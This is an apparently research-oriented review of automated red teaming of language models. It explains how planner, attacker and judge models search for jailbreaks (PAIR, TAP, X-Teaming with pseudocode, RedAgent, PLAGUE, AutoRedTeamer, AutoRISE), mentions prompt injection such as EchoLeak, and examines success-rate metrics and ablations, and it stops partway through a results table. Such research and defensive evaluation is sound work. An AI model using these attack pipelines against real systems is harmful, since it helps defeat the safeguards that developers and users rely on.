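# Red teaming with a planner model and an attacker model: how varied the attacks are and how variety is measured

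## What automated red teaming is and why success rate is not enough

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In a language model, the weakness is usually that some input makes the model write text or take an action its developer meant to prevent. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) lists failures such as leaked personal information, misinformation and insecure code, some of which occur in response to harmless questions.

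At first, people did most red teaming by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic released 38,961 recorded attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Writing attacks by hand is expensive, which limits their number and variety. Automated red teaming uses a second language model to write them. This removes the limit on number, but it is much less clear whether it also makes the attacks varied.

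### Target, attacker and judge

The target model is the model or agent under test. A second model, the attacker, writes messages to it. The judge, which may be a third model or an ordinary program, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The attacker and judge work on one test behaviour at a time, meaning a specific output or action that the target should never produce. The query budget is the number of messages the attacker may send before the team records a failure.

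In an invented example, a garden centre tells its chatbot never to give away the date of the next sale. The test behaviour is "the chatbot states the date". The attacker sends a question, the chatbot declines, the judge marks the attempt as failed, and the attacker reads the exchange and writes a different message. The loop ends when a reply contains the date or when the budget, say twenty messages, runs out.

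A few lines of code can judge that case by looking for a date. Most test behaviours can't be checked this way, and the judges used for them make mistakes. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six judges on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time, but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier, agreed 76% of the time. It counted 7% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 47% of the successful ones. The team chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount successes.

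False alarms are a bigger problem in a search loop than the 7% rate suggests, because the search stops at the first positive verdict and a long search gives the judge many chances to be wrong. The effect was probably small in these experiments. Against Claude 2, the attacker used its full budget of 90 messages on each of 100 behaviours. The judge marked none of the roughly 9,000 replies as a successful attack, so plain refusals, at least, did not trigger false alarms.

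### One message, several messages, planted text

In a single-turn attack, the target receives one message and answers it. A multi-turn attack is spread over several messages in one conversation, so no single message has to contain the whole request. The distinction depends on what the target receives. In the method of Chao and colleagues, the attacker rereads all its earlier attempts, but the target receives each new prompt with no memory of the previous ones, so the attack is single-turn however many rounds it takes.

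Some models seem easier to attack in longer conversations. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had an attacker and a chatbot talk for up to 16 turns. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, under every adversarial method they tried. But more turns don't guarantee a stronger attack. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected attack success rates against GPT-4o for several methods. Their own multi-turn system reached 94.3%, but another multi-turn method, Chain of Attack, reached only 17.5%, compared with 70.5% for a single-turn method called CodeAttack.

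All of these attackers type to the model directly. In prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in content that an agent will read while doing its job, such as an email or a web page. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email make the assistant retrieve and send out confidential company information. In the setting they study, the attacker can plant text only once and cannot change the user's request or intervene afterwards. Some authors also use "prompt injection" for text that a user types to override the developer's instructions, but when the target is an agent, the term usually means planted instructions.

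### HarmBench and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks supply many of the test behaviours in this field. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. It scores most replies with a trained classifier that checks whether the target carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places a tool-using agent in four simulated settings (office workspace, Slack, travel agency, online bank) with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. It scores each case with code that inspects the state of the simulation afterwards.

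Debenedetti and colleagues used code checks rather than a judge model because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a judge that reads the same text.

HarmBench and AgentDojo also define success differently. Under HarmBench's rules, an attack can succeed even if the target's answer is wrong or its code is broken, because the aim is to separate a model's safety from its competence. AgentDojo requires the harmful action to take place, so an incompetent agent can look safe. Consistent with this, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Zhu and Yang also warn that a weak agent's low score may reflect incompetence rather than safety.

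The 629 cases come from pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting: 40 × 6 in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. They therefore cover only 27 attacker goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes over 900 pairs, presumably because the suite has grown, as its designers intended.

### From written questions to searched strategies

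In 2022, Perez and colleagues had a language model write test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and used a smaller trained classifier to judge the replies. Their simplest method gave the attacker model a one-line instruction and sampled from it half a million times. Only 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but that still came to 18,444 failures, found without anyone writing questions by hand. The attacker got no feedback between questions in this method, but in further experiments the team trained it on its successes.

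By late 2023, attacker models were adapting their prompts within a single test. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method from Chao and colleagues, sends the target a prompt for one test behaviour and has a judge score the reply. The attacker then uses the prompt, reply and score to rewrite the prompt. The standard setting ran 30 of these chains in parallel for three rounds each, because a broad, shallow search worked better than a narrow, deep one. The limited variety in the attacks came partly from the researchers, who wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker, each built on a different style of persuasion. PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours against Vicuna, an open model, 48% against GPT-4 and 4% against Llama 2.

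Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which turned the chain into a tree. At each step the attacker writes several variants of a prompt. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work before they reach the target, scores the replies to the rest, and keeps the best prompts for the next step. PAIR is roughly one branch of this tree. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of the prompts with 28.8 queries on average, while the best earlier method succeeded on 60% with 37.7. Without branching, TAP's success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

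In both PAIR and TAP, one model chooses an approach and words the attack in a single step. Later systems split these tasks. In the 2025 system of Rahman and colleagues, a planner writes the strategies and an attacker turns each one into messages. PAIR has since become a mid-strength method. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used it for that reason and classed elaborate multi-agent pipelines among the strongest methods.

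### What the success rate counts

Nearly all the figures above are attack success rates. In the most useful definition, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test behaviours or scenarios on which at least one allowed attempt succeeded:

ASR = behaviours with at least one success ÷ behaviours tested

Not all papers compute success rate this way. HarmBench divides the number of successful test cases by the total number of test cases. If a team makes ten attempts on each of ten behaviours and exactly one attempt per behaviour works, the first definition, which needs only one success per behaviour, gives 100%, while HarmBench's gives 10%. Debenedetti and colleagues score each attack separately, but they also report a version in which a case counts as broken if any attack from a collection succeeds, which is close to the first definition.

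Because the definition requires only one successful attempt, the success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 5%, that is 5% after one attempt, 40% after ten and 99% after ninety. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker that keeps sending near-copies of a failed message gains little from the extra tries, so the real curve flattens sooner, and how soon depends on how different the attempts are.

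Comparisons between papers therefore need care. In *AgentXploit* (2026), one attacker succeeds on 79.2% of AgentDojo's 629 cases, against 52.7% for a rival automated method and 41.5% for hand-written templates. The attacker can revise its attack up to 50 times per case, while the templates are fixed, so part of the gap between them may come from the extra attempts. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and showed that under the word-matching judges then common, changing the length of the target's replies could shift ASR by up to 30%. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) add in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a score from one session may not be reproducible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is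 safer, or which attack is better, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity.

### What the success rate leaves out

Suppose everyone agrees on the definition, the budget and the judge, and that the garden centre example has 100 scenarios in which a customer might get the chatbot to reveal the sale date. Two red teams each break 80 of them, so both report an ASR of 80%. The first team uses only one trick, wrapping the question in a crossword clue. The second uses twelve tricks, including the crossword clue, which accounts for seven of its 80 successes.

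The developer patches the crossword trick and asks both teams to run again. The first team's score drops from 80 to 0. It is useful that one repair stopped attacks in 80 scenarios, but the developer cannot tell whether the chatbot is now robust or the team knew only one trick. The second team still breaks at least 73 scenarios, which gives the developer eleven more weaknesses to work on. Its score could even stay at 80 if other attacks also work in the seven scenarios it broke with the crossword trick. The developer cannot tell this from the first run's records if the team moved on after its first success in each scenario, as PAIR does.

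In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained an attacker model to provoke offensive replies from a chatbot, and its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%. In that run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The trained attacker succeeded far more often than the untrained version but covered a much narrower range of the chatbot's faults.

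Ranking defences by attack success rate (ASR) can also favour one that leaves more vulnerabilities open. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a test of three defences against prompt injection. PI-Guard lowered ASR the most but removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8% and Spotlighting 7.3%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

Scoring against a fixed list of test behaviours also misses some of what a system finds. In a separate test on software repositories, *AgentXploit*'s system found eight vulnerabilities that matched none of the benchmark's known attack paths, so none counted towards its score.

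Some recent work reports variety alongside ASR for these reasons. *ASPIRE* (2026), for example, sorts confirmed vulnerabilities by consequence, injection method and source to check whether a few easy exploits used up the search budget. But the second team's count of twelve tricks depends on someone's judgment, and another reader might see three tricks in a dozen wordings. We therefore need to know how automated systems come to produce varied attacks, how to measure that variety reliably, and what we can learn from the measurements about a thirteenth trick that neither team tried.

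## How a planner and an attacker work together

X-Teaming (Rahman et al.) adds a planner and a prompt optimiser to the usual attacker and judge. The planner writes the strategies but never sends anything to the target model. The attacker follows the strategies one at a time, and the prompt optimiser rewrites a message when the judge's score falls.

Dividing the work lets a team use different models for different jobs. In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the plans and judged the replies, while Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model chosen partly for its low cost, wrote the messages. The planner needs only five calls to write its plans for a test behaviour, while the attacker may write dozens of messages.

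### Writing the plans

An X-Teaming attack plan has four parts. The persona is the person the attacker pretends to be, and the context is that person's reason for starting the conversation. The approach is the general method, and the outline lists what to raise on each turn, starting with neutral topics and ending with the test behaviour.

The planner writes 50 plans in five calls of ten. It is instructed to write strategies that do not overlap and that will earn the judge's top score. From the second call on, the instructions also include plans it has already written, so that it can avoid repeating them.

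The planner writes all 50 plans before the target answers any messages. It is given the test behaviour but no information about the target, so the same plans could be used against any model.

Variety at this stage depends on the planner following its instructions, because no component compares the plans and removes near-duplicates. *JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) includes such a step in a similar loop for models that accept images. Its planner samples and combines tactics from a fixed library, prunes the results to keep them diverse, and passes each remaining one to an attacker that works in images and text.

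X-Teaming's published algorithm then picks 10 of the 50 plans at random and uses only those. This saves money, and because the choice is random, it favours neither the most likely plans nor the most unusual ones. On average, the ten plans are as far apart from one another as the full 50 were.

### The conversation loop

The attacker carries out each plan one step at a time, in a separate conversation of at most seven turns. To write each message, it reads the current step of the plan and the conversation so far. The judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (the full test behaviour) and gives written reasons.

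If the score is at least as high as on the previous step, the attacker moves to the next step. If it is lower, the optimiser rewrites the message using the judge's reasons and the attacker tries the same step again, up to four times. If no rewrite brings the score back to the previous level, the attacker keeps its best attempt and moves on. If the outline runs out before the seventh turn, the planner reads the conversation and adds steps, keeping the same persona and context. A score of 5 ends the conversation as a success.

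In pseudocode:

```
for each test behaviour:
    plans = empty list
    repeat 5 times:
        planner reads earlier plans and adds 10 new ones
    for each of 10 plans picked at random:
        step = 1, bar = 0, rewrites = 0, history = empty
        attacker words a message for step 1
        for turn = 1 to 7:
            target replies; judge scores the reply from 1 to 5
            if score = 5: record a success, end this conversation
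            best = highest-scoring exchange so far on this step
            if best score >= bar, or rewrites = 4:
                add best to history
                bar = best score, step = step + 1, rewrites = 0
                if the plan has no steps left: planner adds some
                attacker words a message for the new step
            else:
                optimiser rewrites the message
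                rewrites = rewrites + 1
```

Suppose the target is an assistant on an umbrella shop's website, and the shop has told it never to reveal this week's discount code. The test behaviour is "the assistant states the code". One of the planner's plans has a returning customer as its persona and the shop's chat window as its context. Its approach is to talk about promotions in general, and its outline is to ask about umbrellas, then how the shop announces its offers, then codes from past offers, and finally the current code. The conversation might go like this.

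| Turn | Step of the plan | Bar | Score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: umbrellas | 0 | 1 | The attacker moves to step 2 |
| 2 | 2: how the shop announces offers | 1 | 2 | The attacker moves to step 3 |
| 3 | 3: past codes | 2 | 1 | The assistant declined, so the optimiser rewrites the message |
| 4 | 3: past codes, rewritten | 2 | 2 | The attacker moves to step 4 |
| 5 | 4: the current code | 2 | 3 | The assistant hinted at the code; the outline has run out, so the planner adds two steps |
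| 6 | 5: an added step that follows up the hint | 3 | 5 | The assistant states the code and the conversation ends |

The first message cannot trigger the optimiser, because the threshold starts at 0 and the lowest score is 1. The rewrite on turn 4 counts as one of the seven turns. The history that the attacker reads holds only the best exchange from each step, so it does not include the declined message from turn 3.

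A step that the assistant keeps refusing can use up most of a conversation. If the assistant had refused every version of the question about past codes, the attacker would have spent turns 3 to 7 on one original message and four rewrites, and would never have reached step 4. A refused step early in the plan also lowers the bar for later steps, because the bar becomes the best score on the latest step, even if that is worse than the score before it. These rules favour persistence within a plan, so a complete change of approach mostly has to wait for the next plan.

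The project page for *𝕏-Teaming* lists the main settings as ten plans, seven turns and four rewrites, which the team chose after trying smaller values. These settings allow at most 70 messages per test behaviour, compared with 90 under PAIR's standard setting. For two Claude models, Rahman and colleagues raised the limits to 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites, which allows up to 500 messages.

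In this design, the judge's scores both steer the conversation and decide whether the attack succeeded. A score that is too low sends an effective message back for rewriting, and a mistaken 5 ends the conversation with a false success. Rahman and colleagues found that the verdicts of GPT-4o, the judge, matched those of HarmBench's own trained classifier 84.5% of the time on average and those of Llama Guard 3 about 69% of the time.

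Each conversation starts with an empty history. If the first plan gets the discount code by asking about past promotions, the attacker has no record of this when it starts the second plan. Nothing carries over to the next test behaviour either. This is wasteful, but it prevents an early success from making the later plans more like it.

The published algorithm also continues with the remaining plans after one succeeds. The umbrella shop would then learn how many of the ten approaches work, which the garden centre in the earlier example could not learn from a team that stopped at its first success. However, the experiments may not have used this feature, because the efficiency figures on the project page are averages of the number of plans needed for a successful attack.

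### Planners with a memory

Other designs carry lessons from one test to the next. *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is built around a store of past experience called Skill Memory. The team defines a "jailbreak strategy" as a general method that many prompts can share. They collected 45 strategies from technical reports and from prompts circulating online, and they list each with its type, a description of how it works and an example.

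RedAgent has four parts. A profile constructor first prompts the target to describe itself and what it does, then chooses a test behaviour that suits the answer. For the umbrella shop's assistant, it would presumably choose something like the discount code. A planner picks a strategy from memory and writes a plan around it. An attacker turns the plan into a single message, and an evaluator scores the reply and records new information about the target.

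RedAgent's planner then decides what to do next. It can restate the goal if the attack has drifted, change the strategy, or keep the strategy and ask the attacker for different wording. If the strategy has often worked before and the failure looks like chance, it can send the same message again. It can also stop. RedAgent's planner looks at the target's reply after every attempt, whereas X-Teaming's planner acts again only after the attacker has used up an outline.

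Skill Memory has a short-term part, which holds the last few attempts with their scores and comments, and a long-term part, which holds the strategy list and summaries of successful attempts. Each summary has tags for the scenario, the strategy and the features that seemed to matter. The planner looks up entries relevant to the current goal. Because the long-term part records successes, strategies that worked become easier to choose again, while little record of a failed strategy remains once the attempt leaves short-term memory.

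That should make the system faster, but it doesn't encourage the planner to try other strategies. Xu and colleagues found that five strategies accounted for more than half of the effective attacks against each model they tested, and that a single strategy accounted for 58.7% of those against one version of GPT-4. That model may have had one large weakness, or the planner may have kept reusing a familiar method. A count of successful attacks can't show which, because it leaves out how often the planner tried each strategy.

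*PLAGUE* (2025) describes a system with a similar memory that also divides the conversation into stages. A planner writes a short plan, and a primer follows every step except the last to build up a conversation. A finisher then continues from that conversation, which stays fixed, and works directly towards the test behaviour. The primer skips the last step because it nearly always restates the goal, and without it the finisher can look for its own way to reach the goal.

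A run allows six messages to the target, including any it refuses. The best setting was a two-step plan, in which the primer follows just one planned step before the finisher takes over. The plan therefore directly guides only the opening of the conversation, not the messages that end it.

PLAGUE scores replies out of ten, with four points for relevance to the goal and two each for compliance, practicality and detail. X-Teaming compares each score with the one before, but PLAGUE uses fixed thresholds. During the primer stage, the judge scores against the planned question. Anything below 7 counts as a failure, because the planned questions look harmless and the target should answer them. During the finisher stage, the judge scores against the test behaviour, and a score below 3 is a failure and one above 8 is a success. After a failure, the system removes the exchange from the target's view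 of the conversation, keeps it in the attacker's record, and tries again.

PLAGUE keeps a library of attack strategies, which starts with two adapted from Crescendo, an earlier multi-turn method. When an attack succeeds, PLAGUE adds the strategy's name, its definition and the questions that worked. It files them under an embedding of the attack's goal, a list of numbers that is similar for goals with similar meanings. For a new goal, the planner receives up to two strategies whose goals have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the new one. If fewer than two qualify, the system adds one strategy at random.

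The library files strategies by goal, so similar goals get similar plans. After one success with the discount code, a test about the date of the next sale would probably start with the discount-code plan in view. The random pick counters this only when close matches are missing, so it should happen less often as the library fills up. *PLAGUE* names a planner that produces more variety as future work. For now, researchers can replace any of the three stages with another method. To get more varied attacks, the team tried a planner from ActorBreaker, an earlier system that builds its plans around invented personas.

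### New methods from the research literature

A memory can return only what has been stored in it, so *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to look for new methods in published research. This agent, called the strategy proposer, searches an academic index for papers on jailbreaking from the past year. It rates each paper for novelty, difference from the methods already in the library, and reported results. It turns the promising papers into proposals and also combines ideas from several papers into methods that none of them describes.

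A language model then turns each proposal into Python code that transforms a test message. The system tries the code on part of HarmBench and revises it if fewer than 30% of the trial attacks work. The library began with four human-designed methods, including PAIR, and the agent added eight.

A second agent does the testing and can write its own test messages from just a risk category, such as "hate speech". A component called the strategy designer reads a test message, picks a method from the library and explains the choice in writing. If the attack fails, it can apply another method on top of the first. Twelve methods give 132 ordered pairs of different methods, though many of those pairs will make little sense.

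The designer uses three kinds of memory to choose methods. The first holds earlier test messages and the methods used on them, and the designer looks up the most similar cases. The second tracks each method's success rate, how many queries it takes and how often the system has used it. The third records what the designer has already applied to the current message. The designer can see from the usage counts which methods it has neglected. Zhou and colleagues want it to balance proven combinations against underused ones, and it uses a language model to do this.

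AutoRedTeamer gains variety by adding attack methods from outside while it runs, which the other planners do not do. Its entry test reduces that variety, because a method that works only on one unusual kind of behaviour could fail a general trial and never enter the library, even though it would show the developer a real weakness.

### Strategies as programs

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, sort red-teaming methods by what they search over: strings of characters, whole prompts (as in PAIR and TAP) or written descriptions of strategies. They argue that in all these methods, researchers write the surrounding program once and never change it. That program decides how a strategy becomes a prompt, which techniques the system can combine and which target gets which attack. The paper's own method, AutoRISE, searches over the program itself.

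A coding agent (Claude Code, in the experiments) edits one Python file that contains the whole method for generating attacks. The agent can adjust a number, such as how often to use a technique, rewrite an instruction, or add a new stage or a rule that sends different attacks to different targets. The code in the file directs a separate language model, which writes most of the wording of the attacks. The researchers wrote the nine techniques in the first version of the file.

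In each cycle, the agent reads the results of the last one, guesses why the score moved, and edits a file to test the guess. A fixed evaluation program, which the agent can't change, then runs the edited file for 300 seconds against the targets. Three judge models from different companies vote on each reply, and an attack needs two votes to count as a success. If the overall score goes up, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the earlier file. Either way, it records its guess and the result in a notebook that it can read in later cycles.

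Of the five designs, AutoRISE is the only one that puts variety into the score:

*S* = 0.60 × success + 0.10 × diversity + 0.10 × novelty + 0.10 × categories + 0.10 × targets

Success is the share of attempts that worked. Diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the cycle's prompts. Novelty is the share of prompts whose cosine similarity to every prompt from the last three cycles is below 0.85. The categories term is the share of eight harm categories with at least three successes, and the targets term is the share of target models with at least one success.

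With these weights, one extra percentage point of success adds 0.006 to the score, enough to offset a fall of 0.06 in diversity. In the novelty term, a technique counts as new again once the agent has gone three cycles without using it.

Gautam and colleagues ran the agent once against four moderately protected models, and three of the original nine techniques produced 90% of the successful attacks. In one run against two better-protected models, two techniques that the agent had invented produced 97%. The team thinks this is because the agent keeps using techniques that work and invents new ones only when those fail. The two runs produced very different collections, so changing the target may have increased variety more than the diversity term did, although with one run of each kind this is only a guess.

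The table compares the five designs. "Between runs" means from one test behaviour to the next or, for AutoRISE, from one cycle to the next.

| System | What counts as a strategy | What it remembers between runs | What pushes it towards variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | A plan for one conversation: persona, context, approach and outline | Nothing | The planner sees earlier plans and has instructions not to overlap with them |
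| RedAgent | A general method with a type, a description and an example | The strategy list and tagged summaries of successful attempts | A list of 45 strategies, and the option to change strategy after a failure |
| PLAGUE | A short plan, stored with a name, a definition and the questions that worked | Successful plans, filed by goal | A random strategy when the library has too few close matches, and a planner that researchers can replace |
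| AutoRedTeamer | A piece of code that transforms a test message | Past test messages with the methods used, and figures for each method | New methods from recent papers, and attention to underused ones |
| AutoRISE | A program that generates attacks | The current program and the agent's notes | Terms in the score for diversity, novelty and coverage, with 40% of the weight |

### Why separating strategy from wording should widen the search

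In each of these systems, one component chooses the attack method before another writes the attack. There is a good argument that this design widens the search, but only experiments like those in later sections can test whether it does.

When a single attacker's question about the discount code fails, the easiest next move is to rephrase it, and everything in the transcript concerns the approach the attacker has already chosen. A planner that writes ten approaches in advance has no failed question to rephrase.

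A small model shows what might be at stake. Suppose that, for a given target and test behaviour, only a fraction *q* of approaches can work at all. Under an approach that can work, each message succeeds with probability *r*; under the others, no wording helps. An attacker with *k* messages that divides them equally among *m* unrelated approaches succeeds at least once with probability

1 − [1 − *q*(1 − (1 − *r*)^(*k*/*m*))]^*m*

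Suppose there is a 20% chance that a given approach can work (*q* = 0.2), each message in a workable approach has a 30% chance of succeeding (*r* = 0.3), and the attacker can send 70 messages (*k* = 70), the X-Teaming limit. If the attacker uses all 70 messages on one approach, its chance of success is about 20%, because it will almost certainly succeed if the approach can work. If it tries ten approaches with seven messages each, its chance is about 87%. The values of *q* and *r* are invented, and the calculation leaves out how one turn of a conversation prepares the next. That preparation is a reason not to try 70 approaches with one message each.

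The result assumes that some approaches fail however the attacker words them. If every approach can work with the right wording, then *q* is 1 and *m* drops out of the formula, so extra plans add nothing. The result also assumes that the approaches are unrelated. If the ten plans are really two approaches, each presented through five personas, the chance falls from 87% to 36%. A planner asked for ten distinct plans could easily produce such a set, since changing the persona is less work than thinking of a new method.

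Another argument for separating the planner from the attacker is that a strategy is probably easier to reuse than its exact wording. "Ask about past promotions first" could help in a test about sale dates, but the sentence that worked on the umbrella shop probably couldn't. RedAgent's memory depends on this, since its planner can apply a stored strategy to a new goal and leave the attacker to find new words. Reusing strategies could also reduce variety, for the reasons given above, if the planner keeps choosing those with the best record.

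Breadth may not require a planner. PAIR got some breadth from its 30 parallel chains, and starting again that often is a good way to avoid getting stuck. But PAIR's chains run independently, whereas X-Teaming's planner has its earlier plans as input when it writes the next ones. Whether this makes much difference depends on how well a language model can detect when it is repeating itself.

The planner may also limit how varied the attacks are. One model with one set of instructions writes all 50 of X-Teaming's plans, so any method that model doesn't come up with will be missing from all of them. AutoRedTeamer also draws on published research, but Zhou and colleagues say the abilities and biases of its component models still limit how varied its strategies can be.

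Different plans can still lead to similar messages. The attacker adapts to the conversation, and *PLAGUE* reports that its attacker departs from the plan to fit the context, which the paper counts as a strength. If the target keeps steering towards the same few topics, ten different plans could lead to ten similar conversations. Rahman and colleagues therefore measured the variety of the plans and of the attacker's messages separately.

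## What success-rate experiments show about adding more plans

A planner is worth having if a second, different plan succeeds on test behaviours where more work on the first plan would fail. Few experiments test this directly. Most measure whether the success rate rises when the attacker gets more plans, and it does, but the attacker also gets more attempts.

### X-Teaming's results on 2025 models

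Rahman and colleagues tested X-Teaming on HarmBench in 2025. With the standard budget of up to 70 messages per behaviour, it succeeded on 94.3% of behaviours against GPT-4o, 98.1% against DeepSeek V3 and 87.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. It reached 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a reputation for resisting attacks, but with a larger budget of 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites.

Because the budgets differ so much, the figures can't show whether GPT-4o or Claude was easier to break. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The two Claude models can be compared with each other, since both faced the larger budget. The older one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was harder to break, with an attack success rate of 67.9%.

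X-Teaming often needed few of its plans. A successful attack used 1.34 plans on average against DeepSeek V3 and 1.61 against GPT-4o, but 4.51 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.0 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The highest success rates are therefore weak evidence of the value of a varied set of plans, because the first or second plan usually worked, though later plans mattered against the more resistant models.

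### Three ablations on 41 behaviours

Rahman and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that each change only one part of a system. All three targeted a version of Llama-3-8B that they had fine-tuned on safety conversations from an earlier multi-turn project. They used HarmBench's validation set, which is separate from the test set used for the headline figures.

Every percentage reported for this set corresponds to a whole number of behaviours out of 41, so the set almost certainly contained 41. The table converts the percentages back into counts.

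| What varied | What stayed fixed | Behaviours broken, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 7 turns, no rewrites | 10 plans: 29 (70.7%); 40 plans: 40 (97.6%); 50 plans: 40 (97.6%) |
| Number of turns | 10 plans, no rewrites | 2 turns: 8 (19.5%); 8 turns: 38 (92.7%); 10 turns: 36 (87.8%) |
| Optimiser tries | 10 plans, 7 turns | none: 29 (70.7%); one: 38 (92.7%); two: 40 (97.6%); three or four: 37 (90.2%) |

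Each behaviour counts for 2.4 points of the success rate, but the large effects are still very unlikely to be due to chance. With 40 plans instead of 10, attacks succeeded on 11 more behaviours. If the extra plans made no difference, 11 changes would all go in the same direction about once in a thousand times.

The small effects could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues suggest that success falls after eight turns because long conversations dilute the context, but it falls by only two behaviours, and two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Success also falls by three behaviours when the optimiser gets three or four tries instead of two. Three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, even if no other verdicts changed.

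The paper also accidentally repeats one configuration, which shows how much results vary between runs. With ten plans, seven turns and four tries against the same model, the success rate is 90.2% in the optimiser ablation and 95.1% in a separate table of settings. That is a difference of two behaviours, as large as the fall after eight turns.

The turn ablation may contain more of this noise. Ten plans with seven turns and no rewrites broke 29 behaviours, and the same settings with eight turns broke 38. One extra turn seems unlikely to explain all nine additional behaviours, although a few plans may have needed just one more message.

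Rahman and colleagues conclude that more plans stop helping beyond 40 to 50, but the levelling off in that range is also weak evidence. Forty plans had already broken 40 of the 41 behaviours, so ten more could have broken at most one more.

### Different plans or more attempts

The rise in success from 10 to 40 plans is almost exactly what we would expect if each plan, whatever its content, had the same independent chance of success. For ten plans to reach 70.7%, that chance would have to be 11.6%. Forty plans would then reach 99.3%, or between 40 and 41 behaviours, and in the experiment the attacker succeeded on 40. Rahman and colleagues instead read the rise as a sign that the attacker needs enough variety in its strategies.

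Variety may still help, since different plans could produce the same curve, but the ablation can't separate the two explanations. It would need another arm in which the attacker repeats one plan 10, 20 and 40 times. In the umbrella shop example, the attacker would run the returning-customer plan 40 times, for comparison with 40 different plans. If the returning-customer plan can't elicit some behaviours however the attacker words the messages, its curve would level off early, and the gap between the two curves would measure what variety adds.

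The optimiser ablation allows a rough comparison between rewriting messages and adding plans. Ten plans with two optimiser tries succeeded on 40 behaviours, as many as 40 plans without the optimiser. Rewrites count towards the seven turns, so the ten plans could send at most 70 messages per behaviour, and the 40 plans up to 280. Against this target, rewriting weak messages raised success with far fewer messages than adding plans did. This may not hold for better-defended targets, where a plan may fail however its messages are rewritten.

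#### A fixed strategy sampled many times

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the missing arm in *MT-JailBench*. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts so that they could swap one part and keep the rest. One experiment compared two attackers that shared X-Teaming's optimiser and its rules for moving between steps. The first used X-Teaming's generator to write its messages and followed a new plan on each run. The second used the generator from Crescendo, which has one fixed strategy of gradual escalation. The second attacker's runs differed only because of a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

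Each attacker had 15 runs at the HarmBench behaviours it had not yet broken. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within a few runs. X-Teaming's rate climbed more slowly, but the two ended about level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can explore varied attacks without an explicit pool of strategies, and that conversation quality matters more than the number of named strategies.

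That is good evidence that a planner isn't necessary. It's weaker evidence about variety, because the two arms differed in more than the number of strategies. Crescendo's generator was the strongest of those the team tested, so a stronger generator with one strategy may have matched a weaker one with fifteen. A cleaner test would use X-Teaming's generator in both arms and give one arm the same plan every time.

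Random sampling also produces some variety. When Zhang and colleagues compared the messages from different runs, X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly less alike than Crescendo's, but over whole conversations the difference almost disappeared. They think the conversations may converge as they approach the test behaviour. If so, the experiment compared two attackers whose messages were about equally varied, so it's not surprising that they did equally well.

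#### Equal budgets

Zhang and colleagues also ran the five attacks under two budgets. The larger budget followed each method's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restart after a failure, so X-Teaming couldn't try its second plan. The table gives the percentage of behaviours on which each attack succeeded, according to that method's own judge.

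| Target | X-Teaming, generous | X-Teaming, tight | Crescendo, generous | Crescendo, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 | 56.6 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 89.9 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.6 | 45.3 | 61.0 | 57.9 |

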